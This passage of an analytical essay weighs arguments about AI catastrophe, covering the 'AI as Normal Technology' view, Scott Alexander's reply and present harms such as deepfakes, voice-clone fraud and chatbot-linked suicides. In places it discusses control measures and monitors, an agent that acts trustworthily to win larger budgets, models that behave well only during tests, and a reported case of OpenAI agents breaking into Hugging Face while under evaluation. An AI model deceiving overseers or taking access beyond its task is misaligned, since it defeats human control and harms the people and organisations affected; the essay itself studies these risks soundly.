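Criticism of the power-seeking theorem and of counting arguments can lower the probability of catastrophe but not rule it out, because it only removes reasons for expecting it. How far the probability falls depends on how heavily a person relied on those reasons. Someone who responds by halving Carlsmith's probabilities for his third and fourth premises, on the difficulty of building safe agents and on damaging pursuit of power, gets a total of 1.3% instead of 5.1%.

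Catastrophe through misalignment would become very unlikely if the human norms an AI learned in training reliably survived every increase in its ability and power. If they only usually survived, the danger would come from the exceptions. The objection that the case for catastrophe can't be tested is a strong reason to distrust anyone who claims to be nearly certain of catastrophe, though it doesn't make catastrophe improbable. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences would match ours, but the theorem, the counting argument and the comparison with evolution don't justify that much confidence.

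None of the five objections covers a machine that someone deliberately trains to seek power. Yampolskiy considers deliberate design the strongest argument against the sceptics. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

A sceptic who relies on moral insight has to assume that there are moral truths, that a superintelligence would discover them and that it would then act on them. Sceptics who rely on training need most of the following assumptions:

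1. Concern for people will be among a machine's aims, and not just something it can describe well.
2. This concern will outweigh whatever the machine could gain from power, even when the gain is enormous.
3. It will survive further training that rewards the machine for getting results.
4. It will still hold when the machine could take over and knows it.
5. Where training goes wrong, the faults will show while people can still correct them.
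6. Nearly all developers will succeed in this, or else people and well-behaved machines will be able to contain the rest.

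## The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a professor and a doctoral student of computer science at Princeton, expect people to stay in charge of AI because people decide what machines get to control. They set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Unlike the arguments of the sceptics discussed so far, theirs doesn't depend on doubting that a machine could outthink people or that it would want to harm them. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they don't count on machines meaning well.

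By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything over several decades. Some readers took the word to mean there was nothing to worry about. In a guide published that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that the title would ideally have been "AI as Technology". They reject the picture of AI as a separate species with a future of its own.

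### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that people often call "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Application turns those methods into products. Adoption is the use of those products by people and organisations, which can require new habits, workplaces and laws. In a talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of software, where language models come first, then code editors built on them, then people making simple apps for themselves.

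New technologies usually spread slowly, even when they are invented quickly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

AI is developed and adopted even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game harms nobody. Self-driving cars also improved by collecting data as they drove and learning from it, but this took over two decades because a mistake could kill somebody. Hospitals also have reason to be careful. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a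 doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no level of capability will suddenly transform the world or put it beyond human control. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025 in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and it changed world politics at once. If a company announced that it had built AGI, people would argue about whether it had, and hospitals and banks would run much as before the next day.

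### Capability and power

Their argument about safety is largely separate and starts from a distinction between capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power, the ability to change one's environment. A model in a chat window may be able to explain exactly how to move money between bank accounts, but it can't move any. If somebody gives it a bank's passwords, its power grows greatly while its capability stays the same.

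In the feared scenario, an AI first gains power as it becomes more capable, then uses that power against people. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step can't be stopped, so they try to prevent the second by giving powerful systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from gaining that power as it becomes more capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow most of their methods for controlling AI from other kinds of engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege", a program gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers, like those in stock markets, halt a system when a measurement passes a set limit. Designers can make an agent's actions reversible, and simpler, more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything automatically,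 or the company would lose business to a competitor without the check.

Narayanan and Kapoor support training models to behave well, but not as the main defence. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, whereas a spam filter can stop a fraudulent email even if an AI wrote it. They expect such defences to help against misaligned AI as well as criminals.

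The distinction is useful, and many stories of takeover do assume that a very clever AI would be very powerful, without explaining why. But a capable AI can also use its abilities to get power that nobody meant to give it. A model good enough at hacking could steal the bank's passwords, and a persuasive enough one could talk an employee into handing them over.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This result makes it harder to assume that human skill in persuasion is close to the limit. It doesn't refute the prediction, however, because people often give to charity willingly, a point Narayanan and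 Kapoor had made about an earlier experiment.

### What a paperclip company would delegate

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the paperclip story with the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would give it control of a factory.

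The same reasoning applies to a company. Suppose a paperclip manufacturer wants an AI agent to buy its steel wire. At first the agent only recommends orders, and an employee places them. If the recommendations are good, the manager lets it spend $1,000 a day, later $50,000, and eventually lets it negotiate contracts. An agent that tried to buy a century's supply of wire, because wire makes paperclips, would fail at the first or second stage, when the mistake would cost the company little. The manager doesn't need a theory of superintelligence to be this careful, because a large mistake would lose the company money and she might lose her job.

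Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of self-driving cars to answer the objection that a rival might skip the stages and win the market. Waymo, the cautious company, did best. Cruise put cars on the road more aggressively and lost its licence, and Uber, which was notorious for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that customers and regulators did not punish careless social media companies in the same way, because it is harder to prove that a news feed harmed a teenager than to blame a car for a crash.

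The example is a good argument against the danger from a machine that misunderstands its instructions, but a weaker one against the danger from a machine that buys wire sensibly at $50,000 a day so that it will be trusted with $50 million. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem, though an important one. Developers already test for it, they can examine a model's internal workings, and advances in AI also improve the detectors. These methods help, but they don't guarantee that detectors will stay ahead of deceptive models.

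We can't assume that the same reasoning applies to armies as to companies. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. A general who expects the enemy to use an untested system may think it more dangerous to wait than to risk a malfunction in his own.

### Resilience and restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. Their example is an asteroid called YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the question. They consider nuclear war different because much of the uncertainty about it comes from events that haven't happened yet. They class the paperclip scenario as the same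 kind of risk as the asteroid, and they decline to estimate its probability because they think such estimates have no sound basis.

They want governments to address this kind of risk mainly through *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This includes protecting whistleblowers, screening orders for synthetic biology, and helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software before attackers do. Most of these measures would be worth having even if superintelligence never came.

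*AI as Normal Technology* opposes nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands, for example by requiring licences or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It argues that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, and that restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose safeguards might fail. But it acknowledges a conflict, because releasing open models may help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but may spread something nobody can control if it isn't.

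In a May 2026 essay, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. He accepted the argument that AI would change jobs slowly, but thought its dangers abnormal enough to justify extraordinary action by governments. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because open models are so close behind the best closed ones.

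They also concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption protects jobs much better than it protects a power grid. And they acknowledge that the US government has done little to build resilience, which takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. If governments won't do that work, the choice may be between imperfect restrictions and very little protection.

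### Scott Alexander's reply

In 2025, Scott Alexander responded for the *AI 2027* team in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disagrees mainly because he expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, after which calculations about what it can't do will be out of date. But several of his objections don't depend on that forecast.

Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most careful users, and that the boldest ones will determine how quickly AI is adopted. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its owners took it down briefly, and then millions of people went back to asking it questions. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but he cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT to make clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve it.

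A doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision herself, so she hasn't transferred power to it in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. But her use of it shows that AI can come into use for consequential work without passing through the stages in the paperclip example.

Alexander adds that his scenario mainly requires AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI, not the whole economy. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. The US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four of them in 2025.

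He also questions whether the slow progress of self-driving cars is evidence of a speed limit for AI. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only ten or twenty hours of practice. The cars needed two decades partly because they learn so much less from each mile, and AI systems may get better at learning. This is a good objection to treating the two decades as a fixed requirement. It is weaker when the delay comes from outside the AI system, as when a drug trial has to wait to see whether patients recover.

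On control, Alexander contrasts ordinary computer security with spying. A good password will keep out most criminals, but an intelligence agency also has to worry about whether its own employees are working for the enemy, because security rules can't fully protect it from someone it has chosen to trust. He accepts that control without alignment may work while AI is close to human ability, and he values the time this would gain, but he doesn't expect control alone to hold against a superintelligence.

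Alexander also rejects the category of speculative risk. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and in early 2020 some people dismissed the new coronavirus because predicting a pandemic outside China still required unproven assumptions. He thinks people who are very unsure whether something is dangerous shouldn't act as if they knew it was safe. That is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend acting, through research and resilience. The dispute is over whether those are enough.

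Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer one critic point by point because they felt he had mostly talked past them, but they did explain why self-improvement plays little part in their argument. They believe the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI itself, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design.

### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three people who wrote *AI 2027* published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini organised the statement, which lists eleven points of agreement. Much of it depends on the concept of "strong AGI", which the five define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply, including learning and working with others.

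Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that things won't be normal at all if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this to happen, because they think such a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world and couldn't be built in a laboratory by scaling up language models. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

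All five authors accept that nobody has solved alignment even for current models, and that AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They want independent audits, and they warn that rapid self-improvement in secret could be catastrophic. They disagree about strong AGI. The *AI 2027* team thinks other forms of control will fail as machines become increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment essential.

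One forecast that both sides shared already looks doubtful, and may have been too cautious. They expected that in early 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently, but OpenAI's mathematical results came less than a year after they wrote that. People still chose the problems and supplied some of the ideas, though, and the forecast may not have been meant to cover mathematics.

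### Whether the warnings come in time

The most important practical difference is about warning signs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's faults to appear in many small failures over years, while people can still limit what machines control. *AI 2027* also expects steady progress, but much steeper. Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

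How steeply AI's abilities grow affects whether a serious incident gives governments enough warning to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a government needs two years after the first such incident to pass and enforce a rule. If AI's abilities double every year, they will have grown fourfold by then, and the warning will have been early enough. If they double every four months, they will have grown 64-fold, so the warning will have come far too late and the rule may apply to systems that no longer matter.

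Warnings can also fail because nobody sees them. In the joint statement, both sides predict that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. The paperclip manager raises the spending limit because the agent has done well so far, but good results are weaker evidence of safety if tests miss many faults. Narayanan and Kapoor's position therefore depends on keeping some limits in place however well an AI system has performed, and commercial success will make that harder.

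They want early warning systems for AI self-improvement, and they planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a way of showing when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They also write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong.

### Adoption in 2026

The adoption figures in "AI as Normal Technology" stop in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Newer data differ between parts of the economy.

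The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026). This figure doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of US firms would be using AI in a little under five years, which would be much faster than electrification but still gradual.

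Large companies are adopting AI agents faster. McKinsey (2026) reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit was only 37%.

The gap between AI's capability and useful products is clearest in software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Coding is among the things AI does best, yet most of the extra work hasn't become finished products that more people want. These findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well.

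The AI companies don't fit it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September the company added that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and it has an interest in looking advanced. Still, agents went from helping with code to writing most of it in little more than a year, at one of the companies where Alexander said adoption would matter most.

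Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that writing code under supervision isn't the same as controlling a company. What OpenAI's agents did in July is harder for them to answer, because they had maintained that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still being evaluated, so agents with tools and network access can evidently do harm before anyone adopts them. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed agent incidents in an essay that September.

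So the evidence supports slow change in the ordinary economy much better than it supports slow change inside AI companies. To make catastrophe unlikely as well as gradual, the normal-technology view needs these assumptions:

1. AI systems will gain power mainly when people give it to them, and won't be able to take much more by hacking, fraud or persuasion.
2. Organisations will keep firm limits on what AI controls even when looser limits would be profitable, and armies and AI companies will do so too.
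3. Dangerous faults will show while the stakes are low, or else the limits will hold without that warning.
4. Self-improvement inside AI companies won't outrun the obstacles outside them.
5. Governments and companies will build enough resilience before they need it, including against attackers and runaway agents that don't have to wait for adoption.

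## The view that the present harms of generative AI come first

Many critics of the extinction debate want governments, researchers and funders to deal first with *present harms*, meaning harms that AI systems already cause or will cause without any large gain in capability. Their argument is about priorities, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's is mostly a forecast of how AI will spread. These critics disagree with one another about what AI will become.

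### Fiction, or a lower priority

Some who hold this view think superintelligence is a fiction. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. "Magical machine gods don't exist," she told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. When journalists ask how she knows, she answers that she isn't the person they should be asking, presumably because she thinks those who predict such a machine have to supply the evidence. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she complained that the companies market faulty systems as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves, when existing law could hold them liable.

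Emily Bender, who wrote the disputed paper with Gebru and others, later wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with the sociologist Alex Hanna. The book opens in late 2023, when Senator Chuck Schumer asked a room of experts for their P(doom), meaning their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The answers ran from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna say that such numbers rest on fantasy, and that the question lets powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while they ignore threats to actual people. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender objects to what she calls "citations to the future". She says nobody excuses a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon on the grounds that a later model will get 50, but people judge AI by what its makers promise.

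Others take the long-term danger seriously but rank it below present harms. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 reply to the Statement on AI Risk, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers accept that a superintelligence could cause human extinction but call this extremely unlikely. They don't want research on the danger to stop, and object only to treating it as a global priority alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

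AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, is less dismissive still. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the organisation, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take risks on every timescale seriously but reject AGI as the sole focus of the debate. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, objects on moral grounds. In a passage quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that AI already threatens or shapes the lives of low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She argues that if society waits for a threat that also includes the most privileged person in the world, it implies that the threats to everyone else don't matter until then. She told Fast Company that Hinton's alarm distracted from more pressing threats.

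Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommended spending most effort on urgent harms now and facing the existential danger later, because there was "still plenty of time". It found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That was a fair reading in July 2025, but it is now out of date. Anthropic's agents now write most of the company's code and, by its own count, lead a quarter of its research. Anyone who accepts the article's reasoning should therefore rank the long-term danger higher than the article did.

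### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case looks roughly like this:

1. The present harms are documented.
2. They fall on identifiable people, often those with the least power.
3. Remedies exist.
4. Attention and money are limited.
5. Speculation about the far future cannot guide policy.

One of Bender and Hanna's examples fits the first three premises well. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because facial recognition software had matched his driving licence photo to a thief in a surveillance video. The detectives admitted the mistake only after he held the picture next to his own face. Three years later, the same kind of error led Detroit police to arrest Porcha Woodruff for a car theft when she was eight months pregnant, although the thief in the footage wasn't visibly pregnant. Both are Black, as are most of the people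 known to have suffered such errors. In 2024 Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit and agreed that its police would stop arresting people on the strength of a facial recognition match alone, a remedy that required no new science.

The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Undark in 2023, doubted that action against extinction would amount to more than vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. He read the word "priority" in the Statement on AI Risk as an admission that money and attention are finite. Richards and colleagues add that governments can pass only a limited number of laws a year. They compare rogue AI to an asteroid strike, a known danger on which the world spends relatively little because it has more pressing problems. The comparison supports their case less than they suppose, because astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the earth, while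 nobody can make a similar estimate for superintelligence. NASA also still thought it worthwhile to crash a spacecraft into an asteroid in 2022 to see whether it could shift the asteroid's orbit. Whether warnings of extinction have taken money or attention from other problems is a separate, empirical question.

The fifth premise has two versions. Richards and colleagues compare the case for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because any chance of hell, which would be infinitely bad, outweighs every finite concern. In both arguments, a sufficiently terrible outcome takes priority however improbable it is. Loi and colleagues make the same objection to *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, because it multiplies a small probability by all the generations that might ever live. They also object that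 the probability of AI catastrophe comes from experts' opinions about something that has never happened, rather than from repeated trials, as with a coin toss.

These are good objections to counting trillions of future people, but they don't apply to someone who counts only the eight billion alive now and thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill them within a few decades. That calculation includes no infinite quantities or hypothetical people. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was for the next ten years.

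A better reason for putting present harms first is that people can tell whether the remedies work. Suppose $10 million of research lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion. That would save eight lives on average, at $1.25 million each. If it lowered the chance by one in a trillion, each life would cost $1.25 billion. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so the research may be worthwhile, but its funders are guessing. Detroit, by contrast, can count its wrongful arrests before and after a new rule.

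In *Fears about AI's existential risk are overdone, says a group of experts*, Agüera y Arcas and the same three colleagues argue that work on present harms also reduces the later danger, while work on the later danger can get in the way of addressing present harms. A rule that AI systems must honestly disclose information about themselves protects people today and would also help against a superintelligence. But limiting the open release of models, to stop one escaping control, makes it harder for outsiders to inspect AI and easier for a few companies to dominate it. Loi and colleagues suggest a less direct way that work on present harms could reduce the later danger. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and weak democracies might be unable to cooperate against an existential threat.

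The first premise holds much better for some harms than for others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that the misuse of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited.

### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery

Image generators learn to connect descriptions with pictures by training on enormous collections from the internet. Bender and Hanna point out that these collections contain a lot of pornography and some child sexual abuse material, because nobody could check every image. "Undressing" apps use such generators to replace the clothes in an ordinary photograph with an invented naked body. A schoolboy can use one on a classmate without any skill, and nearly all the victims are women and girls.

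The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It placed about two thirds of them in the most severe legal category. In February 2026 UNICEF estimated, from surveys in 11 countries, that people had made sexual deepfakes of at least 1.2 million children in one year. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that users of the chatbot Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

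The American clearing house for reports of child abuse imagery received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025. According to Bloomberg, the great majority came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it had gathered to train AI. Those reports are some evidence of what companies use to train their models, but very little evidence of what people make with them.

Generative AI is responsible for almost all of this growth. Faking a convincing nude photograph used to take time and skill, and almost nobody could fake a convincing video. There is strong evidence that the harm is real and growing fast, though nobody has a reliable count of the victims. This harm also comes closest to satisfying all five premises, since the victims can be identified and legislators know what to prohibit. Since May 2026 an American law, the Take It Down Act, has required platforms to remove such images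 within 48 hours of a valid request.

### Fraud by impersonation

Software can clone a voice from a short recording, such as a video on social media. A criminal can type a message and have the software read it to a grandmother in her grandson's voice, saying that he is in jail and needs bail money. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested how convincing cloned voices are in a paper published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Listeners who heard a real voice and its clone thought they were the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

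Businesses are targets too. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants were deepfakes of his colleagues.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted about 22,000 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of about $893 million. Losses across all complaints that year were nearly $21 billion, so the AI-related complaints made up roughly 4% of the total. The true share could be higher, because victims who never learn that a voice was cloned won't mention AI. But some of the victims would have lost their money anyway, since criminals impersonated grandsons and bank officials long before they could clone voices. There is good laboratory evidence that the method works, but how much extra fraud it causes is uncertain. A government would need that figure to rank AI-related fraud against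 other crimes.

### Self-harm linked to chatbots

Developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, which rewards agreement. A chatbot that tends to agree can reinforce despair in someone who talks to it for hours. Safeguards against this can also weaken over a long conversation, as OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025.

That October the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that came to some 1.2 million people a week. The figure shows how many vulnerable people rely on the product, but it doesn't show that the product made them worse, and some of those conversations may well have helped. About one American adult in 20 has serious thoughts of suicide in any year, so users will often mention such thoughts to any product that hundreds of millions of people confide in.

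Ryan McBain and colleagues asked three leading chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and published the results in *Psychiatric Services* in 2025. The chatbots generally handled the least and most dangerous questions as clinicians would advise, but were inconsistent on those in between. The study tested single questions, whereas the best-known deaths linked to chatbots followed months of conversation.

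Several bereaved families have sued AI companies. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, in Florida after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died in 2024. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead, and declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. OpenAI denied liability, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT. Seven more suits against the company followed in November.

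A settlement leaves the question of cause undecided. Generative AI is involved in these cases, but individual cases can't show how many of these young people would have died without a chatbot. The harm is grave, but the evidence about its scale is weak. Companies have acted without better evidence. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

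### Biased decisions

In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias in one system to its source. American hospitals used software to choose patients for extra care, and it ranked them by the predicted cost of their treatment, as a stand-in for how ill they were. But hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the software rated Black patients as healthier. Correcting the error would have raised their share of the places from 17.7% to 46.5%. The bias arose because the developers had chosen a measure that didn't match what they wanted, not because anyone had programmed in prejudice. Those who fear superintelligence expect it to go wrong in the same way.

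This research is some of the strongest evidence for the present-harms position, but most of it isn't about generative AI. Facial recognition, for example, compares images rather than generating them. Bender and Hanna avoid this difficulty by refusing to treat "AI" as one thing. They prefer to talk about automation and ask what has been automated, such as deciding bail, sorting photographs or writing text.

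Research on bias when generative AI makes or advises on decisions has produced conflicting results. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan had three language models rank real CVs, changing only the names. The models favoured white-sounding names in 85% of the tests and Black-sounding names in 9%. A year later, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave several models more realistic hiring instructions and found bias in favour of Black and female applicants, with interview recommendation rates differing by up to 12%. Either bias harms applicants, but the findings don't support a general claim about which groups are disadvantaged, and few employers disclose enough about how they use such tools for anyone to measure the scale of the harm.

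The gravest automated decisions are military. Bender and Hanna describe the Gospel, a system that Israel used to greatly expand its list of targets in Gaza. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites the journalist Yuval Abraham's 2024 report that another system, Lavender, produced lists of people to kill, and that the army bombed many of them at home with their families. The army has denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists and says that such systems only help analysts. The Nation argues that a machine can contribute to mass killing by doing what its users want. This is misuse rather than misalignment, so better alignment would not prevent it.

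### Entry-level work

Employers often give beginners well-defined tasks that language models can do, such as writing simple programs or standard letters. Experienced workers rely more on judgement that nobody has written down. If companies automate the beginners' tasks, they would probably hire fewer beginners before dismissing anyone.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford looked for effects of generative AI on employment in records from America's largest payroll company. In August 2025 they reported that since late 2022 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had fared much better. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19%, though its title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

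Generative AI may not have caused the whole gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford economists tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm, so that a bad year for the firm affected both groups. This only partly solves the problem, because firms in trouble might have cut junior programmers first even without AI.

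Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records up to 2024. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. The two results may be compatible, because firms can stop hiring without harming the people they already employ. The American evidence is suggestive and getting stronger, but the cause is not yet settled. The third premise is also weaker here, since nobody has shown what would bring the jobs back.

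### Election misinformation

In 2024, when more than 60 countries held national elections, many people feared that convincing fakes would spread widely. Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of political deepfakes. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, had used AI-generated newsreaders to protect themselves from their government. The other 39 were deceptive, but they judged that people could have made similar material cheaply without AI, for example by hiring an impersonator or mislabelling an old video. They concluded that misinformation depends mainly on how many people want to believe it, and that making it cheaper to produce changes little.

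The review covers fakes published to a crowd, but not chatbots that argue with one voter at a time and answer her objections. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose June 2026 preprint found AI better than professional canvassers at raising donations, also reported that it out-persuaded champion debaters. Earlier experiments by other researchers found that a short conversation with a chatbot shifted some voters' opinions of the candidates in real elections.

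In experiments, however, people have agreed to talk to the chatbot and stay until the end. A campaign would first have to get an indifferent voter to open the conversation, and its opponents would have chatbots as well. There is good evidence that AI can persuade people and that fakes mattered less in 2024 than feared, but no good evidence that AI has changed the result of an election. The documented harms are often less dramatic. Before regional elections in Germany and a national one in Switzerland, AlgorithmWatch found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation often failed to recognise and protect regional candidates.

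Using the 2024 review to predict the next elections would mean relying on what weaker systems had done. The same worry applies to the present-harms position as a whole.

### Harm so far and harm to come

People who fear superintelligence argue that the size of AI's present harms indicates very little about what more capable systems would do, because those harms come from systems that cannot take over. A government that ranked dangers by their past victims would have put atomic bombs last until 6 August 1945, because they had killed nobody. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in The Nation, compares last summer's incidents to cockroaches, since someone who sees one in the kitchen can assume there are more. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. She felt that the attack was more than halfway to a full takeover, and she wasn't sure that people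 would get such a clear warning again.

Gebru, Bender and Hanna can reply that atomic bombs were possible and that physicists had good reason to believe so. Their ranking of present harms first holds if superintelligence is a fiction. But defending it that way relies on the same premises as the arguments against superintelligence, and those arguments are inconclusive.

Richards and colleagues argue in more detail that the danger would become visible in time for people to respond. They list three ways in which one species has driven another to extinction: competing for its resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. AI can't do any of these while people supply its electricity and chips. To survive without people, it would need fully automated mines, power stations, factories and shipping, or else control of weapons of mass destruction. Every step towards that is a "checkpoint" at which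 people could notice the danger and raise its priority. If a superintelligence tried to manipulate people into building these things for it, they could start by defending themselves with the kind of training and software that already protects them from phishing.

AI does depend on people, which makes sudden extinction much harder to imagine. The checkpoints are less reassuring. A company that automates a mine or a chip factory does it to save money, and nobody is likely to see it as a warning. A machine that still needed people could also cause an existential catastrophe without extinction, by keeping them alive but taking away their power. And OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without passing any of the checkpoints.

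Richards and colleagues also answer that work on present harms is the best preparation for later ones, and they are partly right. If companies had to pay for the damage their agents do, they would probably test them more carefully, and independent audits could look for both discrimination and deception. But removing deepfakes within 48 hours does not help detect a model that behaves well only during tests. Richards and colleagues partly concede this by supporting research on emergent manipulation that no engineer intended.

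Someone who ranks present harms first without denying the later danger therefore has to assume that an extra dollar or law does more good against deepfakes or fraud than against misalignment, and that it can't easily serve both purposes. They must also assume that warnings will come while there is still time to act, and that people will have done enough research by then to know what to do. Loi and colleagues would add that the best preparation is to have institutions already able to hold AI companies to account. Fraud squads and data protection offices would be of some help if a misaligned system caused an emergency, but they would still need someone who understood the AI system.

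## What present systems show about harmful aims

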